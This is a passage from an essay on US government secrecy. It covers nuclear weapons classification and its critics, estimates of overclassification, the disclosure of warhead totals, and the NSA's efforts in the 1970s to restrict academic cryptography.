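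Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons development at Livermore, had tried to correct the same claims from inside. In December 1983 Edward Teller told the president's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted a letter correcting each claim, and called the second claim "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He didn't send either letter because the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not.

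After Woodruff resigned his post and the dispute became public, a congressman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) gave Woodruff only partial support. He had been able to brief Nitze for about two hours. In a January 1984 memorandum, he had described two test results as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", although his unsent letter had objected to similar words from Teller. Other Livermore officials had made forecasts much like Teller's, and the laboratory's scientists disagreed about which statements were accurate.

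A member of the public could not use GAO's report to settle the matter, because the published version replaced the dates in the forecasts with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future". The congressman received the full version in a classified briefing.

In July 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore and told reporters that scientists should not take opposite sides in public if it would damage the laboratory. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff replied that his job was to give technical assessments, no matter which political side used them. He had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable.

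In 2013 James Doyle, a policy specialist at Los Alamos, published an article, written in his own time, arguing for the elimination of nuclear weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, the laboratory's classification office had authorised the article for unlimited release. Three of the laboratory's classifiers later found nothing secret in it, but the chief classification officer overruled them. The Daily Beast's *Senior DOE Official Wants Probe Into Firing of Los Alamos Dissident* reported that this reversal followed complaints from a congressional staff member. The laboratory docked Doyle's pay and cancelled his clearances. In July 2014, a day after the Center for Public Integrity (2014) asked the Energy Department's nuclear agency about the dispute, he learned that he had lost his job.

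The deputy energy secretary rejected Doyle's complaint that Los Alamos had misclassified the article, while another senior official asked the department's inspector general to examine why Doyle had lost his job. Anyone could read the article, but officials could not identify a classified passage without confirming the information in it, so readers could not judge whether the article contained any secrets.

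### Training successors

Future weapon designers learn a kind of judgment from the senior colleagues they will replace, who teach it by reviewing their proposals. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that collects declassified documents, describes this judgment as both communal and hierarchical. The arrangement may produce excellent designers, but the people already in charge decide who qualifies as excellent.

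Galison tried to estimate how much knowledge outsiders cannot reach. American officials took about 33 million classification actions in 2001. Assuming roughly ten pages per action and subtracting what officials declassified, he estimated that secret holdings grew by about 250 million pages that year, while Harvard's libraries added about 60 million. The comparison is crude because many secret pages are routine messages or repeat one another. Still, cleared researchers can read both collections, while everyone else can read only the public one. Galison used the term "anti-epistemology" for the theory of how to cover up knowledge, in contrast to epistemology, the study of how people can uncover and secure it. To decide what to cover up, classifiers must judge which parts of a science matter most.

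### Evidence of mistakes, and the choice of what to release

Between 1944 and 1974, the Manhattan Project, the Atomic Energy Commission and other federal agencies approved thousands of radiation experiments and deliberate releases of radioactive material. In 1994, President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate them. The committee considered nearly 4,000 previously classified experiments. Physics Today reported in 1995 that the committee had found surprisingly few people seriously harmed and few real villains, but a "legacy of distrust". A 1947 Commission memorandum had directed officials to withhold documents about human experiments that might turn public opinion against the Commission or lead to lawsuits. As a result, both people who suspected wrongdoing and officials who had done nothing wrong had to wait decades for the records.

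An outsider can sue for such records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, but judges seldom overrule an agency about what is secret. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* notes that by 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a ruling against an agency's claim that documents were classified. One did so in 1995, in a case against the FBI. Restricted Data is even harder to obtain, because once a judge finds that the Atomic Energy Act covers a document, the judge has little left to review. Secrecy can also block a criminal trial. In 1988 and 1989 prosecutors dropped some charges against Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal, because they could not prove them without classified documents.

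Officials' control over which secrets to release gives them an advantage in an argument, though they can misjudge how readers will respond. The Oppenheimer hearing shows both. The board's chairman told witnesses that the Commission would not take the initiative in publishing their testimony, but within weeks of the hearing the Commission published a transcript with some passages removed. Many details in the missing passages, which the government released in 2014, supported Oppenheimer's loyalty. Yet even the redacted transcript served the Commission poorly because, as Phippen observes, it revealed how unfair the hearing had been.

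### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory tested whether capable people without secret data could design a nuclear weapon, or whether secrecy confined that ability to insiders. Britain, the Soviet Union and France had followed the United States in building the bomb, and analysts called the question of who would be next the "Nth country problem". In the spring of 1964, before China's first test, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

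They could use only published literature and the laboratory's unclassified computing and technical support. They had to avoid classified information and communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the organisers feared that a raised eyebrow in conversation might reveal whether the work was on the right track. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of the design.

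The team judged its design credible without a test explosion, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials around the country. After their last briefing, at Livermore, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the official report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its explosive power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

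This counts strongly against the idea that outsiders cannot acquire the knowledge. Unlike the wartime scientists, the three knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research. But Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their own report has a section on possible security leaks there and in the open literature. Nobody built the weapon, and a country trying to do so would also have needed a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium, which the report put at about $60 million, and several hundred people to run them.

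The physicists in the experiment also could not find out whether they had succeeded until an insider told them. They were supposed to read only public material, but they received high-level clearances before they began because any design they produced would be born secret. Officials disclosed that the team had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, but kept everything else secret. Attendees at the State Department's briefing needed clearances.

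When the Energy Department released the reports decades later, it removed the team's bibliography. The public may read the listed books and articles, but not the list itself. As the National Security Archive accepts, there is good reason to protect the list, which would save a weapons programme a long search. But it would also let outsiders check how much the published sources contained.

### Researchers who reconstructed secrets

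Private researchers have since worked out a good deal of secret history without the backing of a laboratory. John Coster-Mullen, a truck driver from Wisconsin, studied photographs and museum bomb casings and interviewed Manhattan Project veterans. He concluded that the standard accounts of how the Hiroshima bomb was built were wrong, and historians of the bomb took him seriously. Charles Hansen, whose letter ended the *Progressive* case, is a less certain example. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, cites officials who saw similar language in his letter and the government's secret court filings. If they were right, part of his reconstruction came from insiders.

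The size of the American arsenal is a cleaner test because the government eventually published it. In May 2010 the Pentagon disclosed that the stockpile had held 5,113 warheads the previous September. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, who estimated the number from budgets, treaty declarations and other open records, had come within about a hundred of it. Their method had been good for years, but until 2010 readers could not tell a good estimate from a bad one, and officials could decline to discuss either. Kristensen and Norris knew roughly how many warheads there were but lacked the standing to settle the question. That problem is easier to fix than ignorance, since the government needed only to publish one number.

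A critic can count warheads more easily than judge whether an old one still works, because judging that requires test data and design details that no budget document contains.

### Cleared reviewers and rival insiders

Defenders of the system reply that elected officials and independent scientists with clearances can judge for the public. The best-known example is JASON, a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, that has studied technical problems for the government since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium ages inside warheads. Official planning had assumed that the plutonium parts might last 45 to 60 years. JASON agreed with the laboratories that most types would last at least a century, which weakened the case for quickly building a large factory to make replacements. The government published a summary, so voters and members of Congress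 without access could use the conclusion even though they could not check the data.

JASON's independence depends partly on its sponsors. The group chooses its own members, and in 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency stopped funding it after it refused to admit candidates the agency had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the group's main contract, and the Energy Department's nuclear agency kept the group going. Sponsors also choose most of the questions, so they can usually avoid asking ones they don't want answered.

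The weapons laboratories also check each other. In 1995, when the Clinton administration was seeking a ban on nuclear tests, JASON concluded that the United States could keep confidence in its existing weapons without testing. But according to the American Institute of Physics, Hazel O'Leary said the Defense Department "was not comfortable" without an independent review of Los Alamos's work, which Livermore would provide. Rival designers are well placed to find each other's technical mistakes, but they are less likely to ask whether the country needs two design laboratories.

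Congress is entitled to reports on secret defence programmes, but these are only as reliable as the information that programme managers pass upwards. A 1987 law requires the Defense Department to report to congressional committees every year on its most restricted programmes, although the Secretary can limit some reports to a few senior members. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026), an essay on the B-2 stealth bomber, argues that the reporting framework that grew out of the B-2 programme shows that oversight and secrecy can be balanced. However, the law was in force throughout the development of the A-12, the Navy aircraft that Galison cites as a failure of secrecy. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the A-12 was on course. Within weeks the contractors admitted serious delays and extra costs, and in January 1991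 he cancelled it. Although Cheney was an insider, information about the problems had not reached him either.

Disagreement among insiders helps outsiders only if they can hear it. In 1979 Ray Kidder of Livermore sent Hans Bethe documents he considered relevant to the *Progressive* case, some derived from a Soviet physicist's 1976 disclosures. Morland (2002), who published their correspondence, notes that Kidder's first letter stayed classified until May 2001. The court and the public could have used this exchange between two leading weapons scientists while the case was open.

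Richard Garwin is the strongest counterexample to the claim that knowledgeable critics cannot speak. Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025), in *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser*, credit him with contributions to thermonuclear weapons and reconnaissance satellites. While advising the Nixon administration, he publicly criticised its plans for a defence against Soviet missiles. He and Bethe had already explained in *Scientific American* in 1968 how an attacker could defeat such a system with decoys, an argument that readers could follow without secret data. Unlike DeWitt, Woodruff and Doyle, who all depended on the laboratories they criticised, Garwin had an employer outside the weapons programme. He joined IBM in 1952 on condition that he could spend half his time advising the government, according to Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*.

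### Skill that documents do not contain

Part of the insiders' advantage would remain even if the government published everything. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and by working beside others who have it. In the 1960s, James Frank had similarly disputed the belief, held by many people after the war, that a spy could pass on the secret of the bomb on a few sheets of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

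Surgeons and pilots have tacit knowledge too, so it cannot by itself explain why weapons designers are unusually hard to replace. Secrecy limits where a weapons designer can practise, though cost and danger would keep most universities out of the field anyway. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that a few able people can get further using books than Frank's remark implies, at least when designing a simple weapon on paper, but it does not show that they could maintain a modern arsenal. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and designers who joined the laboratories after that learned from simulations, old test data and longer-serving colleagues.

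## How much is kept secret without need, and why

Apart from practical skill, much of what outsiders lack is written in documents, and officials decide which documents stay secret. People inside the system have complained for nearly seventy years that officials keep too many secret. In Senate testimony, Goitein (2023) cited a 1957 government commission whose members had received information marked "Confidential" that could have qualified for the label "only by the widest stretch of the imagination".

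Overclassification means keeping information secret when releasing it would not do enough harm to justify the secrecy. It deprives outsiders of evidence about the incumbents without protecting anyone.

### Why honest officials withhold too much

If an official releases a document and harm follows, investigators can trace the release to her, and she may lose her clearance or her job. But if she withholds a harmless document, the people who could have used it may never learn that it exists. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, attributes overclassification partly to fear of repercussions for failing to protect information and to a lack of accountability for classifying it improperly.

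The executive order on classification allows agencies to punish people who overclassify, but it is hard to find a case of an agency doing so. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, with keeping classified documents, including an email headed "What a Success". J. William Leonard had earlier run the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that checks how agencies classify. He complained to the office that the email contained nothing secret and asked for action against the officials responsible. The office rejected his complaint.

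Suppose an official expects a wrong release to hurt her 100 times as much as a wrong refusal, while for the country it is only ten times as bad. She will release a document only if she puts the chance of harm below about 1%, but the country would want it released if the chance were below about 9%. She will therefore withhold everything between 1% and 9%, even if she has nothing to hide. The numbers are invented, but the gap appears whenever an official's penalties are more lopsided than the public's losses.

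More documents stay secret without need when several agencies must approve their release. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026), Lauren Harper noted that the State Department often approves a release only for the CIA to overrule it. If five agencies must all agree, and each independently approves 80% of harmless documents, only about a third of those documents will be released.

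Some motives for secrecy are more trivial. A 1976 CIA study, excerpted in Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), found that some offices published at the highest level of secrecy because this gave their reports more status. One office routinely added specially restricted material to its reports so that a fast in-house press would print them the same day.

Most classification decisions also involve no new judgment about whether secrecy is needed. An employee who draws on a classified source copies its marking onto the new document, which officials call derivative classification. Agencies reported about 49 million derivative decisions in fiscal year 2017, against 58,501 original ones (Information Security Oversight Office, *2017 Report to the President*). A single cautious decision can therefore spread through hundreds of later documents. Employees are supposed to follow written guides,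 but inspectors who examined nine guides in 2024 found faults in eight (Information Security Oversight Office, *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). Three of the guides lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user.

Restricted Data is born secret and stays secret if nobody acts, so an official does not even have to copy a marking. The Atomic Energy Commission's second director of classification found it hard to conclude that a release met the 1946 Act's strict test. Quist describes the same habit in the army, which in 1946 blocked any information its declassification guide did not expressly list as open. The project's scientists objected, and the army agreed to let expert reviewers use their judgment.

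### Estimates from people with access

The best-known estimate comes from a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It concluded that the volume of secret scientific and technical information could fall by "perhaps as much as 90 percent". The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its nine members included Edward Teller. The task force consulted defence officials, admirals and weapons scientists, but described no sample of documents.

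The task force wanted to achieve part of the 90% cut by ending secrecy sooner, so the figure does not mean that 90% of those secrets were unjustified from the start. It also expected secrecy to continue for war plans, intelligence sources, negotiations and weaknesses in weapons. Its members guessed that tightly held information stayed secret for about five years on average, and advised against counting on vital information to stay secret for more than one year. They suspected that classification sometimes kept knowledge from America's friends more effectively than from its enemies.

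In the 1990s Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), chaired by Senator Moynihan. Its members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms, the former CIA director John Deutch and the Democrat John Podesta, so its criticism was bipartisan. It concluded that federal secrets are "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret", as Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) reported. Leaks had become almost routine, and the commission thought the government would protect its real secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall. The task force had made the same argument in 1970. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, contrasted trying to prevent every possible loss with concentrating on the losses that would matter most. The commission studied rules and procedures rather than a sample of secrets, so its findings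 explain how unnecessary secrecy arises but don't measure how much there is.

William Florence, a retired Air Force classification official, thought in the early 1970s that 99% of the Defense Department's classified documents did not qualify for classification under a strict reading of the rules. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said in 2004 that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret, according to Unredacted. That same year, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that about half of classified material might not need to be secret.

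Florence, Kean and Haave were judging different things. Florence put the total at 20 million documents or more, and could have read only a tiny part of them. Kean read intelligence on one subject, after the attacks had made some of it less sensitive. Haave helped to run the system, which gave her a reason to put the figure low. She still put it near half, which is good evidence that the excess is large, but not that it is exactly half.

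Nobody has a neutral sample of secrets, which would require drawing documents at random and showing them to judges with no stake in whether they stay secret. The judges would need clearances from the agencies under examination, and they might still disagree about how much harm justifies secrecy. A 1947 review came closer than most estimates because about 120 scientists and engineers read the documents themselves. They examined some 1,200 atomic energy documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. The sample was not random, though, since the laboratories had presumably put forward documents that looked safe to release.

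### Counts and costs

Government statistics are a better measure of how much agencies classify than of how much they classify unnecessarily. *Number of New Secrets in 2016 At New Low* (Aftergood, 2017) reports that agencies made 39,240 original classification decisions in 2016, down from more than 230,000 a year a decade earlier. The number rose by 49% in 2017. Aftergood thought the long decline probably reflected a real reduction in secrecy, but warned that the count treats major and trivial secrets alike.

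The Information Security Oversight Office then stopped publishing these totals. Its director, Mark Bradley, explained in the office's *2018 Report to the President* that he wanted more uniform and accurate ways of collecting data. The 2017 counts are still the latest for the whole government. They are probably the source of the claim in *Senate Hearing 118-57* that officials create 50 million new classified documents a year, although the office had counted decisions, not documents. When inspectors visited one agency that had reported hundreds of classified documents in 2024, they found that most were email replies and forwards.

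In 2024, 1,661 officials could make original classification decisions, down from about 4,100 in 2001. Secrecy may not have shrunk to match, since some of these officials had not made a decision in more than a decade. The Pentagon's store of classified material was still growing in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Officials can also withhold information without classifying it. The Pentagon has asked for the power to exempt "controlled unclassified information" from public-access law, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

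The last full estimate of the cost of classification was $18.39 billion for 2017, not counting contractors. Agencies spent $102.58 million of this, or about 0.6%, on declassification. Most of the money went to computer systems, buildings, background checks and management, and the government would still need much of this if it kept no needless secrets. Later figures are too erratic to add together. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the oversight office could not tell whether the spending had changed or only the way agencies recorded it.

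The office also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents its inspectors read in 2024. Most were labelling errors, such as a missing list of sources, so the rate is weak evidence of whether the contents should have been secret.

### What happens on appeal

The interagency panel that hears outsiders' appeals has members from the State, Defense and Justice Departments and other parts of the executive branch. The panel released more information in 316 of the 338 documents it decided on in 2017 (93%), and in 26 of 33 in 2024 (79%).

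These rates are strong evidence that agencies withhold too much from people who appeal, because the panel's members are insiders with no obvious wish to embarrass the system. But the rates are poor evidence about secrets in general, since requesters choose documents they hope to get, and many of those are old. One appeal decided in 2024 concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. In 2017, 76% of incoming appeals reached the panel because an agency had missed its one-year deadline, so a release often corrects a delay rather than a considered refusal.

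Agencies are much less willing to overrule themselves. In 2017, employees and contractors with access to secrets formally challenged 721 classifications. The agencies upheld 638 and changed 58, or 8%. Only three of the challenges came from the six largest intelligence agencies. These challenges mostly concern current documents, which may deserve more protection than old ones, so who was judging may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 93%.

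Few people can use the panel in practice. It decided 14 appeals in 2024 and closed another 44 on administrative grounds, while about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace it would need about 20 years to clear the queue, even if nobody filed another appeal. The panel works under the executive order, so it cannot release Restricted Data.

### Mistakes and self-protection

When an official refuses to release information, outsiders can't tell from the refusal whether the official is mistaken or has something to hide. Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* gives examples that suggest different motives. The Army classified a modern version of the bow and arrow, which looks like unthinking caution. The Air Force classified pictures of transport planes refitted with plush lounges for senior officers, which looks like embarrassment. The History News Network's *Systematic Overclassification of Defense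 Information Poses Challenge for President Obama's Secrecy Review* reports that the Air Force released a censored history in 2009 that concealed a nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, even though historians already knew about the alert. Officials gain nothing from hiding what historians have already published, so this was probably a mistake.

On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood sent a memorandum to an official at Oak Ridge, the Atomic Energy Commission's centre in Tennessee. He wanted documents about human experiments withheld and marked "Secret". The experiments included injections of plutonium into eighteen hospital patients between 1945 and 1947. The memorandum is unusual because Haywood wrote down his reasons. He was concerned about public opinion and lawsuits, and he gave no military reason.

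President Clinton's committee on radiation experiments found that this thinking was not limited to one officer. Oak Ridge officials had also consulted the Commission's insurance branch about removing passages from scientific papers that might encourage people to claim compensation. Some of the secrets the committee examined had reasons other than self-protection. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so the government could test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. Officials had a military reason to hide the purpose of the test at the time, but it is much harder to justify keeping the release secret from people living downwind until 1986.

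Secrecy that has a sound security reason can also hide a hazard from the people exposed to it. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge used huge quantities of mercury to process a material for hydrogen bombs. In 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the records, the Energy Department disclosed that the plant had lost or could not account for about two million pounds of mercury. Officials had kept the figures secret because they may have helped an adversary estimate the production of bomb material, but residents could also have learned from them how much mercury might be in their streams.

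Courts have seldom been able to tell which motive led officials to keep something secret. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that releasing it would endanger secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. A daughter of one of the victims found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance but not how the secret equipment worked. When the families sued again, a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, partly because the Air Force might honestly have feared revealing how the B-29 worked. The judges and the families had the whole report by then but still disagreed about why officials had withheld it.

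### The openness initiative

On 7 December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began releasing large amounts of nuclear information. She disclosed 204 unannounced nuclear tests, about a fifth of all American tests. Outside researchers had already detected many of them from seismic records. She also released figures for plutonium production and acknowledged the plutonium injections. In 1996 her department published an account of all the plutonium the government had made or acquired. It showed 2.8 tonnes more on the books than inventories had found.

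In 1995 the Department of Energy began a review of everything it kept secret. Albert Narath, a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers nuclear weapons, led the review. The reviewers, mostly technical experts with clearances, reported in January 1997 that much information could be released but that the most sensitive design data needed stronger protection. Their report is evidence that insiders can recommend giving up secrets when a political leader asks them to.

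Other agencies were opening old files at the same time under Clinton's 1995 order. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997), declassification had never been faster, though many agencies were openly defying the new requirements. In their hurry, some agencies released pages that contained Restricted Data.

Congress responded in October 1998 with a law that Senator Jon Kyl had promoted. It stopped agencies from releasing old records automatically unless someone had checked them page by page or found them highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets. A law passed the next year, amid accusations of Chinese spying at the weapons laboratories, extended the checks to records already on open shelves. The reversal was partial, because O'Leary's main disclosures stayed public. The laws still slowed the release of diplomatic and military files that had little to do with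 nuclear weapons.

By 2006, Energy Department reviewers had surveyed some 200 million pages and found about 6,640 that contained nuclear secrets, according to the National Security Archive. The search had cost roughly $22 million, or $3,300 for each page found, which the archive considered a waste. A defender of the search could answer that the harm from a release depends on what a page contains, not on how rare such pages are. Outsiders cannot judge that harm because they cannot read the pages.

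### Warhead totals

The size of the nuclear arsenal is a good test of whether secrecy depends on danger, because the government has repeatedly published the number and then withheld it. The number is Formerly Restricted Data, so the Energy and Defense Departments must agree on each release. In 1994 they released yearly totals for 1945 to 1961, and in May 2010 they released the rest of the series up to 2009.

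| Warheads at the end of September | Total | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5,113 | May 2010 |
| 2017 | 3,822 | 2018 |
| 2018 | 3,785 | October 2021 |
| 2019 | 3,805 | October 2021 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | October 2021 |
| 2021 | 3,713 | July 2024 |
| 2022 | 3,708 | July 2024 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | July 2024 |

In 2019 the Trump administration refused to release the total number of warheads in the US nuclear stockpile for 2018, saying only that it could not be declassified "at this time". The Biden administration published the missing figures in 2021, then refused requests for newer ones until 2024. The total changed by about 3% at most between 2017 and 2023, so it is hard to see how the danger of publishing it could have risen and fallen twice. Officials may have wanted to hold the number back as a bargaining chip with Russia or China. That would be a policy reason, which the public could have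 debated if officials had stated it.

Officials have even tried to make published numbers secret again. In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird published a chart showing that the United States had 54 Titan and 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By 2006 reviewers were blacking out those figures in copies of Cold War documents.

In 2026, each new total is still secret until the two departments agree to publish it. Outsiders lost another source of evidence in February, when the New START treaty expired. The treaty had required the United States and Russia to exchange counts of their deployed warheads.

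### The case for caution

Defenders of the system reply that a reviewer sees one document at a time, while an adversary may combine many. The government made this argument against *The Progressive*, and it has some force. Even Tolman's committee, which favoured releasing a great deal, advised against circulating its full list of releasable topics, because the list gave an overall picture of the bomb project. But the argument can apply to almost any document, and only someone who knows the whole secret can tell when it is true.

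Review is also expensive. Agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working on declassification in 2024, and records accumulate much faster than people can read them. Software may reduce the cost. By June 2024 the State Department had used artificial intelligence to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables. But expense does not explain every delay. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) called for the release of a summary of the intelligence on al-Qaeda that presidents had received before September 2001. The summary is 7,000 words long, which a reviewer could read in an hour.

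The best reason for caution is that nobody can take back a mistaken release. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump said one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify whatever he wanted. A former official then warned that careless releases could ruin cyber tools, damage foreign relationships or get people killed. That risk justifies treating a wrong release as much worse than a wrong refusal, as in the earlier example, where the ratio for the country was ten to one. It does not justify the much higher ratio that officials face when only a wrong release can end their careers. A refusal can be irreversible too. All eighteen patients injected with plutonium were dead by the time the *Albuquerque Tribune* began identifying them in November 1993.

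## Cryptography from the 1970s to 2026

Cryptography is the science of codes that keep messages private, and cryptanalysis is the study of how to break them. In the early 1970s, an American outside government had nearly as much trouble learning either subject as a physicist had learning about hydrogen bombs. Thirty years later, university and company researchers were designing codes that the government used for its own secrets and finding faults in codes the government had designed. This history shows what outsiders can do once they have the knowledge that secrecy denied them. At the end of 2026, officials were considering new limits on part of the field.

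### A near monopoly on codes

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. President Truman created it in October 1952 with a top-secret memorandum that was still classified in 1980. The *US Government Manual* did not mention the agency until 1962, and no NSA director testified publicly to Congress until 1975.

William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist of his day, made nine inventions between 1933 and 1944. The government thought two of them too secret even for a confidential patent application. Congress paid him $100,000 in 1956 because he had never been free to sell most of his work. According to a biographer cited by the House Committee on Government Operations, the NSA later told Friedman that it was making one of his papers, published in 1922, confidential.

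This monopoly weakened when banks and other businesses began sending valuable data between computers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which a person publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her and keeps a second key secret to decrypt them. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical way to do this.

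Academic cryptographers often depended on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. In 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told an NSF official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The official held up new grants while lawyers checked, but neither they nor the NSA's legal office knew of any such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of cryptography, but later in the meeting they said they would have to get a law passed.

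The NSF agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for technical comment, but refused to accept secret advice of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later, one of the NSA visitors wrote to thank the NSF for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants, which it had not agreed to do.

In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal, for reasons unrelated to their merit. The NSA wanted to pay for them instead. Adleman said he would not take its money. He wondered whether the agency would stop his funding if it wanted to classify his results and he refused.

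### The 1977 letter and the export rules

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published much of the new research. He warned that researchers who discussed cryptography might be breaking export law.

The law was vague enough to make this a serious threat. The State Department's arms regulations listed cipher devices as munitions, and a researcher could "export" technical data by describing it to a foreigner at an American conference. Published information was exempt, but a footnote made authors responsible for getting any approval they needed before publishing. A contractor for the Commerce Department noted that publishing information could violate the rules even though the information would be exempt once in print.

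The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that Meyer had written on his own initiative, as a member of the society. Researchers still had to take the letter seriously. At a conference in October 1977, three months after Meyer wrote, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers were more confident that they could defend a professor than a student.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms regulations were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on private cryptographic ideas. It added that the government might lawfully review papers before publication if it had precise guidelines and fair procedures. The NSA's lawyers disagreed, and the opinion stayed unpublished until a House subcommittee released it in 1980. In February of that year the State Department clarified that basic theory needed no export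 licence, but that procedures "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application" did.

### Secrecy orders on inventors

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the NSA a more direct power. If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. The inventor may discuss it only with people who already knew of it. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. A national emergency Truman declared in 1950 kept the older orders in force without review until March 1979.

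Between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders were usually in force in the 1960s and 1970s. Most covered work by the government or its contractors, but in 1979 the Patent Office issued 43 on applications that arrived without classification markings. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could ask for compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, or about one for every thousand orders.

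On 21 April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering a device to protect computer data. Violating it could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order did not explain why the device was dangerous, how long the order would last or how he could appeal. Davida was supposed to name everyone he had sent his technical report to, though his department might have given a copy to anyone who asked. Around the same time the NSA obtained an order on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and two others had invented.

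Both cases reached the newspapers. The Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic mistake by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. The Energy Department's current rules for nuclear information instead favor openness when there is doubt.

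Inman then required a board of senior employees to approve every order. The agency gave up 62 orders in one year and kept seven, six of which covered inventions from the 1930s. Friedman had applied for a patent on one of these inventions, a cipher machine, in 1936, and the Patent Office granted it in 2000.

For the government, the Act has a large gap because it applies only to people who seek patents. Inman said that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead, the question of an order would not have arisen.

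### Inman's case for limits

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. He wanted a discussion of what might lie between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom". In this and later statements he described two ways open research could damage national security.

The NSA could eavesdrop only on governments whose codes it could break. If an academic published a way to break such a code, those governments would learn they were exposed and switch to a better one, perhaps one that another academic had designed. Outsiders might also discover the principles behind America's own cipher machines and publish them, which would help foreign codebreakers. In either case, the author might not know that the paper had done harm.

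Inman thought private research could benefit the country and did not want to stop it. In a January 1979 speech he proposed that any limits cover only a central core of critical information. The government would have to prove the need for each restriction, a court would review it, and people who lost money would receive compensation. These safeguards were stronger than anything in the Invention Secrecy Act or the born-secret rule. But he also told *Science* that the NSA would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Commission had.

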